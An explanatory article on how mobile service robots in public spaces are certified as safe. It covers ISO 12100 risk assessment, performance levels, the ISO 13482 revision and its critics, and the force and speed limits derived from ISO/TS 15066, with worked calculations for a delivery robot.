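# Safety certification for mobile robots that share public spaces with people

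## How a robot is judged safe enough to use

Safety certification is how a manufacturer shows that a mobile robot is safe enough to work near people. Depending on the product and the country, a test laboratory or a government-appointed body may take part. The methods come from factory machinery, where fences kept most people away from moving parts and the rest were trained. Meal-delivery robots on sidewalks, security robots in car parks and two-legged humanoids have no fences around them, and most people they meet are untrained. Engineers call these service robots, meaning robots that do useful work for people outside industrial production.

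The people around a service robot may be operators, users or bystanders. An operator controls or supervises the robot, either on the spot or remotely. A user, such as a customer collecting a meal, gets something from it. (In machinery standards, "user" can also mean the company that buys the machine and puts it to work.) A bystander is near the robot but neither controls nor uses it. The manufacturer can train operators and write instructions for users, but it has almost no way of reaching bystanders.

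The common method is ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition in force in mid-2026 dated from 2010. Its planned replacement, the draft *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same sequence of steps and adds material on machine learning and cyberattacks.

ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which applies to all machinery. A type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, such as safe distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as pressure-sensitive mats. A type-C standard covers one machine or family of machines, and it takes precedence where it differs from the other types. ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, is type C. For hazards that a suitable type-C standard covers, the designer can follow it and skip the separate risk estimate. All other hazards go through the full ISO 12100 process. The designer still has to set the machine's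 limits and identify its hazards every time, to find any that the type-C standard leaves out.

### The steps of ISO 12100

In this vocabulary, harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving mass or a robot that can tip over. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The standard does not cover damage to property, pets or the environment.

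The designer begins by fixing the limits of the machine. These include its intended use, the space it moves in, its lifetime, and conditions such as rain, dust and temperature. They also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Developers of self-driving cars use a similar concept, the operational design domain, which is the places and conditions in which the maker says the vehicle can operate safely. For a sidewalk robot, it might be the paved sidewalks of two mapped districts, in dry weather, at up to 6 km/h.

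The next step is to list the hazards in every phase of the robot's life, from transport to scrapping, both when it works properly and when it malfunctions. ISO names component failures, software errors and damaged floors among the causes of malfunction, and the new draft adds unintended self-evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence. A delivery robot's list would probably start with its moving mass, wheels that can run over a foot, a lid that can pinch fingers, the battery, and a low body that people can trip over.

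The designer then estimates the risk of each hazard. The probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone could avoid the harm. Most designers have too little data for a numerical estimate, so they make a qualitative one. ISO warns them not to take a clean accident record as a sign of low risk, which matters for any product that has been on the street for only a few years.

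After estimating a risk, the designer decides whether to reduce it. ISO 12100 sets no numerical threshold for this decision. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and, at a minimum, the law. In practice, designers usually stop when further feasible measures would no longer reduce the risk significantly. This depends heavily on judgement, so two competent engineers can disagree about the same robot.

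Where the risk is too high, ISO prescribes the order of remedies:

1. Change the design: less mass, less speed, no sharp edges.
2. Add safeguards, such as a guard or a sensor that stops the machine.
3. Tell people about the risk that remains, through warnings, instructions and training.

Design changes come before safeguards, and safeguards before warnings, because a light robot stays light, whereas safeguards can fail and people ignore manuals. A designer may not use a warning in place of a practicable design change or safeguard. The only warnings bystanders get are lights, sounds or stickers, so their safety depends almost entirely on design and safeguards. After each measure, the designer checks whether it has created a new hazard, such as the added mass of a thick bumper, and repeats the process.

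### Safety functions and performance levels

Many safeguards on a mobile robot consist of sensors, electronics and software. A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk, such as stopping when a laser scanner detects a leg. Engineers call this a protective stop because the control system triggers it, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button.

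How dependable must such a function be? ISO 13849-1, a type-B standard, has a procedure for this, which DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains in its handbook on the standard. The designer imagines the machine without the safety function in question and makes three choices:

- **Severity.** S1 is a slight injury that normally heals. S2 is a serious one, usually irreversible, or death. A supplementary rule puts the line at two days off work.
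- **Exposure.** F2 applies if people enter the danger area more often than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. Otherwise the choice is F1.
- **Possibility of avoidance.** P1 means that a person could escape under certain conditions, P2 that escape is hardly possible.

A branching diagram converts the answers into a required performance level (PL), graded from a to e. Three mild answers give PL a, and three bad ones give PL e. The required level is between a and c for a slight injury and between c and e for a serious one.

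Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone. The last column converts the rates into years of non-stop running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure, on average, every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
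| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These intervals are far longer than one robot's design life of perhaps 20 years, so they make more sense for a fleet. A thousand robots that each run 3,000 hours a year run a total of three million hours a year. At PL d, that fleet would have between 0.3 and 3 dangerous failures a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at the time.

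Failure rates add up along the chain from sensor to brake. Suppose a scanner contributes 6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the motor drive 5 × 10⁻⁸. Each part would meet PL e by itself, but their combined rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which meets only the lower level, PL d.

A low failure rate is not enough to earn the grade. The designer must also show that the software and the development process meet the standard, because nobody can put a sensible failure rate on a programming mistake. The rate also covers only breakdowns. If a scanner sweeps a flat plane 20 cm above the ground and misses a child's arm reaching down from above, nothing has broken. The mistake is in the specification, and it does not change the grade.

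### A worked example: the robot behind you

In a hypothetical example, a 35 kg delivery robot is driving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, when a pedestrian ahead of it stops to look at a phone. The robot fails to stop and hits the back of the pedestrian's legs with about 39 joules of kinetic energy, and the pedestrian falls. The hazard is the robot's moving mass, and the hazardous event is its failure to stop.

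Severity is the parameter open to dispute. DGUV tells designers to assume the usual consequences of an accident, which for a healthy adult may be a bruise. Under ISO 12100, designers must consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, which for an 80-year-old includes a broken hip. The designer cannot rule out meeting an 80-year-old on a public sidewalk, so the severity rating is S2 (serious injury).

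Exposure is easier to rate. On a busy street the robot passes somebody far more often than every 15 minutes, so the rating is F2. Each pedestrian is near the robot for only a few seconds, but that does not lower the rating to F1, because DGUV does not allow the designer to distinguish between one person exposed many times and many people exposed once.

ISO 13849-1 uses a table of factors to rate whether a person could avoid the hazard. A single factor in the worst column is enough for a rating of P2, which means avoidance is scarcely possible. The robot has two such factors, since it moves faster than 1 m/s and a person facing away cannot perceive it. Capping the speed in software would not change the rating. The designer may count only physical limits on speed, because the control system might be what has failed.

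S2, F2 and P2 give PL e, the highest level. The standard allows the designer to lower this by one level if they can show that the hazardous event is unlikely, for instance from the accident history of comparable machines with the same protective concept. A maker of a new kind of robot will struggle to find comparable machines. In practice the designer would look first at ISO 13482, which has its own requirements for the performance of safety functions.

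The designer could instead have gone back to the first remedy and geared the motor so that the robot could not exceed 0.25 m/s. The pedestrian still could not see it coming, so P2 would still apply. But the energy would drop to about 1 joule, S1 would be defensible, and the required level would fall to PL c. The robot would also need more than an hour to cover a kilometre. ISO ranks a machine's ability to do its job below safety but above cost, and a delivery company would presumably reject this design.

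So the designer keeps the speed and specifies a protective stop, including what triggers it, how quickly the robot must come to rest and what has to happen before it can move again. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of a quarter of a second and braking at 2 m/s², the robot needs about 0.94 m to stop. The scanner must therefore detect a standing pedestrian from further away than that every time, on the surface assumed in the braking calculation.

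### Who checks, and what a certificate covers

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. For most machines in the European Union, the maker carries it out, records the risk assessment and test results in a technical file, and signs a declaration of conformity. The maker can run the tests itself or pay a laboratory of its choice. If the product follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal), the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

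For some products, EU law requires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, to take part in the assessment. From 20 January 2027, these products will include safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. ISO 13849-1 requires only the people who validate the safety functions to be independent, and they can be colleagues of the designers.

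A certificate means that a laboratory or notified body assessed a particular version of a product against particular requirements and found that the product met them. It does not mean that the robot is free of risk, since ISO 12100 presumes that some risk always remains. It also does not cover uses outside the stated limits, or a later version whose safety software the maker has changed without repeating the relevant checks. The requirements themselves can also have gaps that a layperson would not expect. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft second edition of ISO 13482, contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so a certificate based on that draft would leave open whether a delivery robot can cross a street safely.

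Performance levels also depend on stated limits. The ISO 13849-1 definition, as quoted by IDEC, a maker of industrial switches and sensors, refers to performing a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". Every step of ISO 12100 after the first depends on what the designer foresaw in that first step.

### Why a public space strains the first step

In a factory, the list of limits can be nearly complete because the owner knows who has a key, what the floor is made of and which jobs people do at the machine. The working draft of ISO's *Robotics*, a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots, by contrast, may meet people of any age or ability.

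ISO 12100 includes members of the public in a machine's use limits, even those with very little awareness of its hazards, such as children. But its method finds hazards largely by going through tasks, such as setting, feeding, cleaning and clearing jams, and a pedestrian has no task at the robot. This makes hazards to pedestrians hard to list. Someone may walk past the robot, sit on it, tie a dog to it, or step backwards into it while taking a photograph. It will also encounter white canes, pushchairs, people asleep on the ground and people in costumes unlike anything in the test set. Even a long list of such cases doesn't show that the ones left out are harmless.

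The rule on misuse fits these robots badly too. The new draft leaves out misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable. Kicking over a delivery robot is illegal in most places but easy to predict. On a strict reading, the designer may leave the kick out of the assessment, even though someone could then trip over the fallen robot on a dark sidewalk.

A maker can reduce the hazards it has to assess by narrowing the robot's operational design domain to fewer streets, daylight and low speed. This helps with surfaces, traffic and weather, but much less with people, because the maker can't control who uses those streets. It also works only if the robot can tell when it has left its domain. In a situation the designer didn't list, the robot usually stops and calls a remote operator. Stopping is usually safe for a factory machine, but a robot that stops halfway across a road, or in the only gap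 wide enough for a wheelchair, creates a new hazard that the designer must also list.

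## ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots

ISO 13482 gives designers of service robots a starting list of hazards, with requirements for each. The edition in force in mid-2026, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types of robot. Mobile servant robots move around and fetch things or give information. Physical assistant robots, such as an exoskeleton that helps someone stand up, support a person's own movements. Person carrier robots transport people. A delivery or security robot is closest to a mobile servant robot, although it doesn't serve most of the people it passes.

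The 2014 edition covers robots that travel at up to 20 km/h, but this limit only defines the standard's scope and does not mean that ISO considers the speed safe near people. At 20 km/h a 35 kg robot has about 540 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 14 times as much as at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 m/s.

ISO marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", so a manufacturer can comply without following any of the recommendations. The standard groups hazards under fifteen headings, from battery charging to navigation errors. Some rules are easy to check. Raconteur's *What happens when your robots go haywire* quotes one that requires designers to prevent "the insertion of any part of the human body" into accessible holes or gaps. An inspector can test this with a probe the size of a child's finger.

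Collisions are much harder to write rules for. ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed at the time, but said future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Other countries have built on the 2014 text. The Standardization Administration of China's *Robots and robotic devices* (2018), for example, adopts it unchanged, so a new ISO edition will not change the Chinese standard until China revises it too.

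### Has ISO published the second edition?

ISO was revising the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 by November 2021. It sent a draft to its member bodies for comments and a vote between 27 August and 19 November 2024, and registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed the revision at that stage and had not yet replaced the 2014 edition.

Some evidence suggests that the new edition of ISO 13482 has already been published. The testing firm Intertek advertises a webinar on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" (EN marks the European version) in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. A catalogue entry for the European version of ISO's draft also showed a publication date of 22 March 2026, but in April its status was still "Not Published". The most likely explanation is that both relied on a planned date that then slipped. The British standards body, BSI, also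 has an undated entry for the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, on its portal for standards in development. This is only weak evidence that the edition is still unpublished, since portals can be out of date.

A manufacturer's claim of conformity with ISO 13482 in mid-2026 referred to the 2014 edition. The final text of the second edition may differ from the 2024 draft.

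### What the 2024 draft changes

In its proposal for the revision, ISO explained that the 2014 edition paid too little attention to the hazards specific to each type of robot, because the service robot market was then at an early stage and experience with real applications was limited. ISO wanted the revision to use what manufacturers had since learned from certification.

ISO also admitted that the 2014 requirements did not fully reflect the limits of the market for robot parts. Correcting this could be sensible, because a requirement for a safety-rated sensor is no use if no supplier makes one that fits on a small robot. But a committee could use the same reasoning to relax a requirement that current parts can't meet, and ISO did not specify which requirements it meant.

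The 2024 draft covers service robots in both personal and professional use. It clearly includes a security robot in a private car park, whose maker previously had to argue that it resembled a personal care robot. The draft drops the clauses on person carriers, adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and covers wearable robots in detail.

ISO set out to write requirements for each type of robot, but only wearable robots have a main clause of their own. Delivery robots, security robots and humanoids all fall under one general clause, whose fourteen headings match those of the 2014 edition almost one for one.

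The scope of the 2014 edition included domestic animals and property where appropriate. The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions animals. Under the draft, a robot that injured a guide dog would presumably count as hazardous only because the owner might be harmed as a result.

### Four steps for each hazard

Most hazard clauses in the draft have the same four parts after a general introduction: inherently safe design, safeguards, information for use, and verification and validation. The first three follow the order of risk-reduction measures in ISO 12100. Verification means checking that the robot meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is then safe enough in its intended use.

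Suppose a 35 kg robot carries parcels through a shopping centre at 1.5 m/s. ISO 13482 leaves much of the detail to the maker, but the robot's designer could work through the steps like this.

To reduce the risk from collisions, the designer first makes the robot lighter and slower and rounds its edges. The designer then adds a safeguard, a protective stop triggered by a laser scanner, perhaps with a pressure-sensitive bumper as a backup. Information for use includes a manual for the centre's staff and lights or sounds for everyone else. For verification, an annex to the draft gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance.

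The braking test matters because stopping distance depends on the floor. On dry tiles the robot stops within 0.94 m, like the delivery robot in the earlier example. If a spilled drink halves the braking to 1 m/s², it needs 1.5 m. If the maker tested it only on dry tiles and it begins its stop 0.94 m from a standing shopper, it would hit them on the wet floor at about 1.1 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy.

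**Autonomous decisions and actions.** A robot can make a dangerous decision even when none of its parts has failed. For example, it might mistake a crouching toddler for a bag and pass 10 cm away just as the toddler stands up. The designer can make wrong decisions less frequent or limit the harm they cause.

Limiting the harm is usually easier. The designer can leave fewer decisions to the robot, for instance by fixing its routes and keeping it out of the play area. A separate scanner can stop the robot near anything in its path, regardless of the decision software's output. The robot can also call a remote operator when its confidence in a decision is low. Staff should learn from the manual which decisions the robot makes by itself.

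This clause is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an error happens less than once in *n* trials, a tester needs about 3*n* trials without an error. Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions about people per hour, and the maker wants fewer than one dangerous error per million hours, the limit PL d sets for breakdowns. That means fewer than one dangerous error in 100 million decisions, and showing it would take about 300 million faultless trials with realistic people. No maker will stage that many encounters. It is far easier to test a scanner that only has to detect that something is there.

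The clause on this subject takes up about a page in the 2014 edition and about a page in the 2024 draft.

Localisation is the robot's estimate of its position, and navigation is how it finds its way from there. A robot that relies on counting wheel turns, with an error of 1%, could be 2 m out after 200 m, enough to put it at the top of a staircase when its estimate places it in a corridor. The designer can plan routes that stay well away from stairs, correct the position estimate against fixed landmarks, and add a downward-facing sensor that stops the robot at an edge. Staff need to know that moving a kiosk may require a new map. Testing should include a centre that has changed since the robot last mapped it, and one so crowded that people block the robot's view of the landmarks.

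Localisation errors also limit how much a restricted operational design domain can achieve, because a robot with an incorrect position estimate may not detect that it has left the domain.

ISO has published a two-part technical report, ISO/TR 23482, to help manufacturers apply the 2014 edition. One part, ISO (2019), gives design guidance, including for people with little experience of risk assessment, and covers all service robots. The other, described in BSI's *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482*, contains test methods, including tests of how reliable a robot's autonomous decisions and actions are. But the manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment, and ISO lets it conclude that other tests are acceptable. The test methods therefore don't require it to test for a hazard it overlooked, such as toddlers crouching next to bags.

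### Zones around the robot and the required performance level

Operational spaces are zones in which a robot's control system must behave in a certain way. The monitored space is the area the sensors cover. The safeguarded space lies within it, and detecting a person there triggers a safety function such as slowing down. The protective stop space is closer to the robot, and detecting a person there makes the robot stop. A robot may also have a restricted space, which its limiting devices keep it from leaving.

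These zones let a robot drive fast when nobody is near. Slowing from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s in the safeguarded space cuts the stopping distance from 0.94 m to 0.19 m, so the protective stop space can shrink too. A robot 0.6 m wide needs 0.56 m² of clear floor to stop at the higher speed. In a crowd of two people per square metre, that area contains one person on average, and the robot would hardly ever move. At 0.5 m/s the area is 0.11 m², and somebody would be in it roughly a quarter of the time. The robot could move forward slowly, but it would often stop in front of people walking behind it or towards it.

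Under the draft, the designer rates severity, probability and avoidance for each safety function, much as in ISO 13849-1. These ratings determine the required PL or the required safety integrity level (SIL), a parallel scale from another machinery standard, IEC 62061. An annex of about 17 pages sets the performance requirements, and another contains a worked example.

The annex on performance requirements is binding, whereas every annex in the 2014 edition is informative. This should make it harder for makers of similar robots to arrive at very different levels for the same protective stop.

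### What the draft leaves out

The draft does not apply to:

- robots that travel faster than 20 km/h
- toys, and robots that fly or travel on water
- industrial robots and driverless industrial trucks
- medical devices
- cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have IEC standards of their own
- robots for the military or "public force" applications
- autonomous cargo carriers covered by IEC 63281-2-2, a standard that matters for delivery robots on sidewalks.

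ISO 13482 excludes public force robots, so its coverage could depend on who buys a robot. If a shopping centre and a police department bought the same patrol robot, only the shopping centre's would be covered, although people walking past either one would be equally vulnerable to injury.

The draft also has gaps on road traffic and the transport of people. It can still apply to a robot that crosses streets, but it contains no requirements for the crossing. If the parcel robot also serves a building across the road, the maker has to assess the crossing with the general method of ISO 12100 or find another standard. The draft also covers robots with several intended uses as long as one of them is in scope, so a buyer who sees ISO 13482 on the data sheet could easily assume that the standard covers the other uses too.

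The draft revision affects person carriers the most. They are one of the three robot types in the 2014 edition, but the draft has no requirements for them. Once ISO withdraws the 2014 edition, their makers will have to find safety requirements elsewhere.

The draft also refers designers to other machinery standards, including ISO 13855, on how far to place a safeguard from a hazard, and ISO 15534, on body measurements. A footnote to both tells designers to consider whether the data on the human body are relevant to the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

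Under ISO 13855, designers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The parcel robot takes one second to stop. In that time it travels 0.94 m and an adult walking towards it travels 1.6 m, so the scanner would have to detect the adult about 2.5 m away. For a child running towards it at 3 m/s, the distance is about 3.9 m.

A designer who takes the footnote seriously would set the scanner for children. But ISO gives no figure for them, and the footnote refers to intended users. A child running past the robot in a shopping centre is a bystander. In 2014 ISO raised the prospect of better figures for children and elderly people, but the draft published ten years later has this footnote instead.

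### The case that ISO 13482 neglects bystanders

The best-developed criticism of the 2014 edition is *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021), by Pericle Salvini, Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard. They argue that this edition cannot guarantee people's safety in public because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. In their view, it implicitly treats public spaces as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices. They say it overlooks three properties of public spaces: crowds, social norms (including how much distance people expect others to keep), and misbehaviour.

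Crowds, family groups and pranks can each turn a reasonable safety function into a hazard. A protective stop protects the person in front of the robot in an empty corridor, but in a dense crowd leaving a train it can trip the person behind, who was looking over the robot. A robot that keeps a legally and physically safe distance may still cut between a parent and a child, and the parent may lunge after the child. People also push robots over, ride on them or box them in as a joke, and the robot's reaction may endanger a bystander.

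BSI's consumer guide to the 2014 edition, *Robots at your service*, supports this reading of who the standard was written for. It describes robots that fetch objects, do simple domestic tasks, transport people and carry out caring duties, and the vulnerable people in it are elderly or disabled users. The guide simplifies the standard for consumers, but its focus matches the standard's title, which refers to personal care.

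The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 arguably covers crowds and misbehaviour indirectly. ISO 12100 requires designers to consider members of the public and foreseeable misuse, and ISO 13482 has a clause on people who are unaware of the robot. Its introduction also calls for a risk assessment of the particular application.

This answer is only partly convincing. A type-C standard lists hazards that an individual designer might miss, but it also lets the designer skip a separate risk estimate for those hazards. If the committee was thinking of living rooms when it wrote the clause on collisions, a manufacturer could apply the clause to a robot in a railway station and believe in good faith that the collision risk was covered.

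Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard left open whether ISO should close the gaps in ISO 13482 or write a new standard for public spaces. The 2024 draft closes some of the gaps. It includes professional service robots, which brings more robots in public places under the standard. It also has a clause on lifts, and an annex gives an example of how to evaluate a robot that boards one. Lifts are the only cramped place that robots share with strangers to have their own clause, and none of the draft's headings concerns crowds.

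The draft's clauses relevant to social norms cover mental stress, making people aware of the robot and showing its status. These could help a person work out what the robot is about to do, but they concern what the robot communicates, not how it should move among people. The draft also defines allowed contact as any contact that the manufacturer permits. Bystanders have no way of knowing what that includes, so someone who leans on the robot while tying a shoelace may be making contact that the manufacturer never allowed for.

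The gap is widest for misbehaviour towards the robot. A clause on unauthorised use and the new one on cybersecurity deal with people who try to take control of the robot, but not with people who kick it. The clause on instability in a collision may help here, since a kick is much like any other impact, and a robot that stays upright after being hit by a trolley will probably survive a kick of similar energy. None of these clauses deals with someone who sits on the robot or covers its scanner with a coat.

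### Lee's objection to the revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in Daejeon, South Korea, thinks the standard falls short even in homes. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that a robot continually changes what a person does, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. Testing the robot on its own therefore leaves out part of what makes it dangerous.

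This can happen in a corridor with a robot that passes every test. The robot moves left to let a person with a walking frame pass, the person moves the same way, and both change direction again. On the third change the person loses their balance, although the robot has touched nobody and every safety function has worked.

Lee also objects to the usual remedy of narrowing the conditions of use. A household humanoid is valuable because it can work in uncontrolled surroundings, with children, visitors, pets and clutter, so one that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults would not be much use. A shopping centre has even less control than a household over who walks in, though it can keep robots out on the busiest days.

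Lee then asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard should use as its reference. Care robots are often intended for older adults, but Lee argues that the working groups do not systematically represent them. The footnote on body data is an example. When the available figures may not fit elderly people, the draft instructs the designer to consider the problem but leaves each maker to settle it alone.

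Lee says the standard has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the interaction between person and robot. The draft's definitions support this, since a "hazardous speed" or "hazardous force" is defined as one that creates an unacceptable risk, which leaves the maker to work out what is unacceptable. In its introduction to the interview, IEEE Spectrum claims more broadly that the update does not set limits or propose testing methods that might address the complexities of human-robot collaboration. This would be wrong as a description of the whole draft, which has a speed ceiling, binding performance requirements for safety functions and, for most hazards, a part on verification.

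Lee's complaint about missing enforcement is weaker. ISO standards are voluntary, and only governments can ban a product or fine its maker. Standards of this kind gain legal effect through annexes like the two in the draft, which relate its clauses to the EU's current machinery directive and to the regulation that replaces it. Lee also doesn't propose a test that the committee could adopt. In a first attempt, robots might meet volunteers who walk with frames, sticks or pushchairs while testers count how often somebody stumbles. The test would need a pass threshold, and choosing one would mean answering Lee's question about acceptable risk.

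Members of the ISO committee do not appear to have replied to Lee in public. The closest thing to an official view comes from a spokesperson for the BSI committee that handles the British version of ISO 13482, who told Raconteur that existing standards "are not keeping up with new developments such as humanoid robots". The spokesperson was not responding to Lee, and the remark is more about new kinds of machine than about how people react to them.

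### UL 3300, the North American counterpart

A maker who sells in North America also has to deal with UL 3300, an American safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek presents it as a North American requirement alongside the European rules, so a robot that meets ISO 13482 still needs a separate check against UL 3300. Both standards cover robots that visitors to a hotel, shop or school might meet, but their scopes differ. UL 3300 names entertainment and education robots in its title, while ISO defines its field by personal and professional service and excludes toys. A small talking robot in a classroom could be plainly covered by UL 3300 but a borderline case under ISO 13482, depending on whether its maker sells it as a teaching aid or a toy.

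## How hard a robot may hit a person: force limits and crash tests

ISO 13482 leaves each maker to decide what force is hazardous. Makers who want numbers can use ISO's limits for industrial robots, which specify how hard an arm may press on or bump into a factory worker. They can also use crash-test research, which borrows methods from the car industry. Researchers drive a robot into an instrumented dummy and estimate how likely the impact is to break a bone.

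A 35 kg delivery robot would have to stay below about 0.2 m/s to meet the factory force limits, but crash tests with heavier robots found little risk of serious injury from the impact itself at speeds up to about 1.5 m/s. A fall after the impact could still cause serious harm.

### Limits written for factories

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots (industrial arms that share a workspace with people without a fence). A technical specification has less standing than a full ISO standard. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four ways of sharing the workspace:

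- The arm stands still while a person is in the shared space (safety-rated monitored stop).
- A worker leads the arm by hand (hand guiding).
- The arm slows down or stops to keep its distance from people (speed and separation monitoring).
- The arm may touch people, but too gently to injure them (power and force limiting).

In February 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous when it holds a knife.

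The contact limits did not change, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the physics behind them. They are now in Annex M, which is informative (not binding), while the annex on separation distance is binding. So in principle, an installer could use other contact limits and justify them in the risk assessment.

ISO did not write these contact limits for sidewalks. ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, excludes service robots and any use "when the public, all ages or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). It also leaves out the hazards that arise when a mobile base carries an arm. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide to the contact limits, excludes service robots too. A maker may still use the figures for a delivery robot, since ISO has no comparable table for the public, but must then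 justify them for children and frail people, whom ISO did not have in mind.

### A limit for each body region

Blunt and sharp surfaces hurt people in different ways, so force limits apply to blunt surfaces and pressure limits apply to edges and corners (DGUV, 2019). A wide, soft pad spreads the load enough to make the pressure negligible, but the force can still overload the tissue underneath or knock someone over.

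The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away. In clamping (quasi-static contact), the robot presses the body part against something solid. In a brief impact (transient contact), the load lasts less than half a second and the body part can recoil. For most regions the limits for a brief impact are twice as high. These are some of the values that DGUV prints:

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Brief impact force (N) |
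|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none given |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none given |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 440 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 260 |

A robot fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. On the shin, a brief 260 N impact exceeds the doubled pressure limit of 440 N/cm² only if it acts on less than about 0.6 cm². A rounded bumper therefore reaches the force limit first, while the corner of a cargo lid first reaches the pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the force limit in proportion to the contact area when that area is known to be larger than 1 cm². DGUV's rule does not allow this, because the force limit is meant to protect people from wide, soft contacts, where the pressure is low.

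The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small plunger, described in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it.

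The force limits have a weaker basis. Zanella and colleagues also trace them to the Mainz study, but DGUV, which commissioned that study, attributes them to a review of 180 publications. The limits mark the force at which injuries too slight to count as "minor" on the usual medical scale begin to occur. They are doubled for brief impacts, and that factor also comes from the literature, so the 260 N limit for a bump on the lower leg is the product of two estimates.

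Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, later tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure gauge and calculated new limits for all 29 points. In its report for DGUV, the institute called the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because they came from a literature survey that nobody had checked on human subjects. ISO kept the 2016 values in the 2025 edition.

The table has no brief-impact values for the skull and face. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that a robot arm cannot reach a worker's head, and Fraunhofer IFF summarises this as a ban on impacts to the head and neck. That is feasible at a workbench, but on a sidewalk, a robot that comes up to an adult's hip is at head height for a three-year-old. ISO has also drafted limits for contact between people and machinery in general, but they cover the body only up to the shoulders.

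### From a force limit to a speed limit

A maker cannot program a robot to hit people with 260 N, but it can limit the robot's speed. The formula that connects the two is

v = F / √(μk)

where v is the highest permitted speed at impact, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the robot with the mass of the body part.

Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation, which treats the flesh as a spring between two masses. A robot of mass m moving at speed v hits a stationary body part of mass h. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is mv / (m + h). By then, the two have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = mh / (m + h), and the spring has stored all of it. A spring of stiffness k under force F stores F² / 2k, so setting the two expressions equal gives the formula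 F = v√(μk). Whether the body part then bounces off the robot doesn't affect the peak force, because the peak has already passed.

For a 35 kg delivery robot that bumps a standing adult's lower leg, the inputs are:

- F = 260 N, which is the 130 N clamping limit in DGUV's table, doubled for a brief impact
- k = 60 N/mm, or 60,000 N/m, from DGUV's table of spring constants
- h = 75 kg, the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back.

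The reduced mass is 35 × 75 / 110 = 23.9 kg, which gives a speed limit of 0.22 m/s, about a seventh of a brisk walking pace. At 1.5 m/s the same formula predicts a force of about 1,800 N, nearly seven times the force limit. This figure is rough, because flesh over a shin bone stops behaving like a simple spring at much lower forces.

A leg trapped between the robot and a wall can't recoil, so the reduced mass becomes the full mass of the robot. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has no separate speed formula for this case. They recommend using the full robot mass with the lower clamping limit, which gives the last column below.

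| Robot mass | Leg free to move | Leg trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 35 kg | 0.22 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| 60 kg | 0.18 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| 133 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

For a robot arm, ISO counts the load plus half of the arm's moving mass, a rough allowance for the parts near the base that hardly move. A delivery robot moves as a whole, so all of its mass counts.

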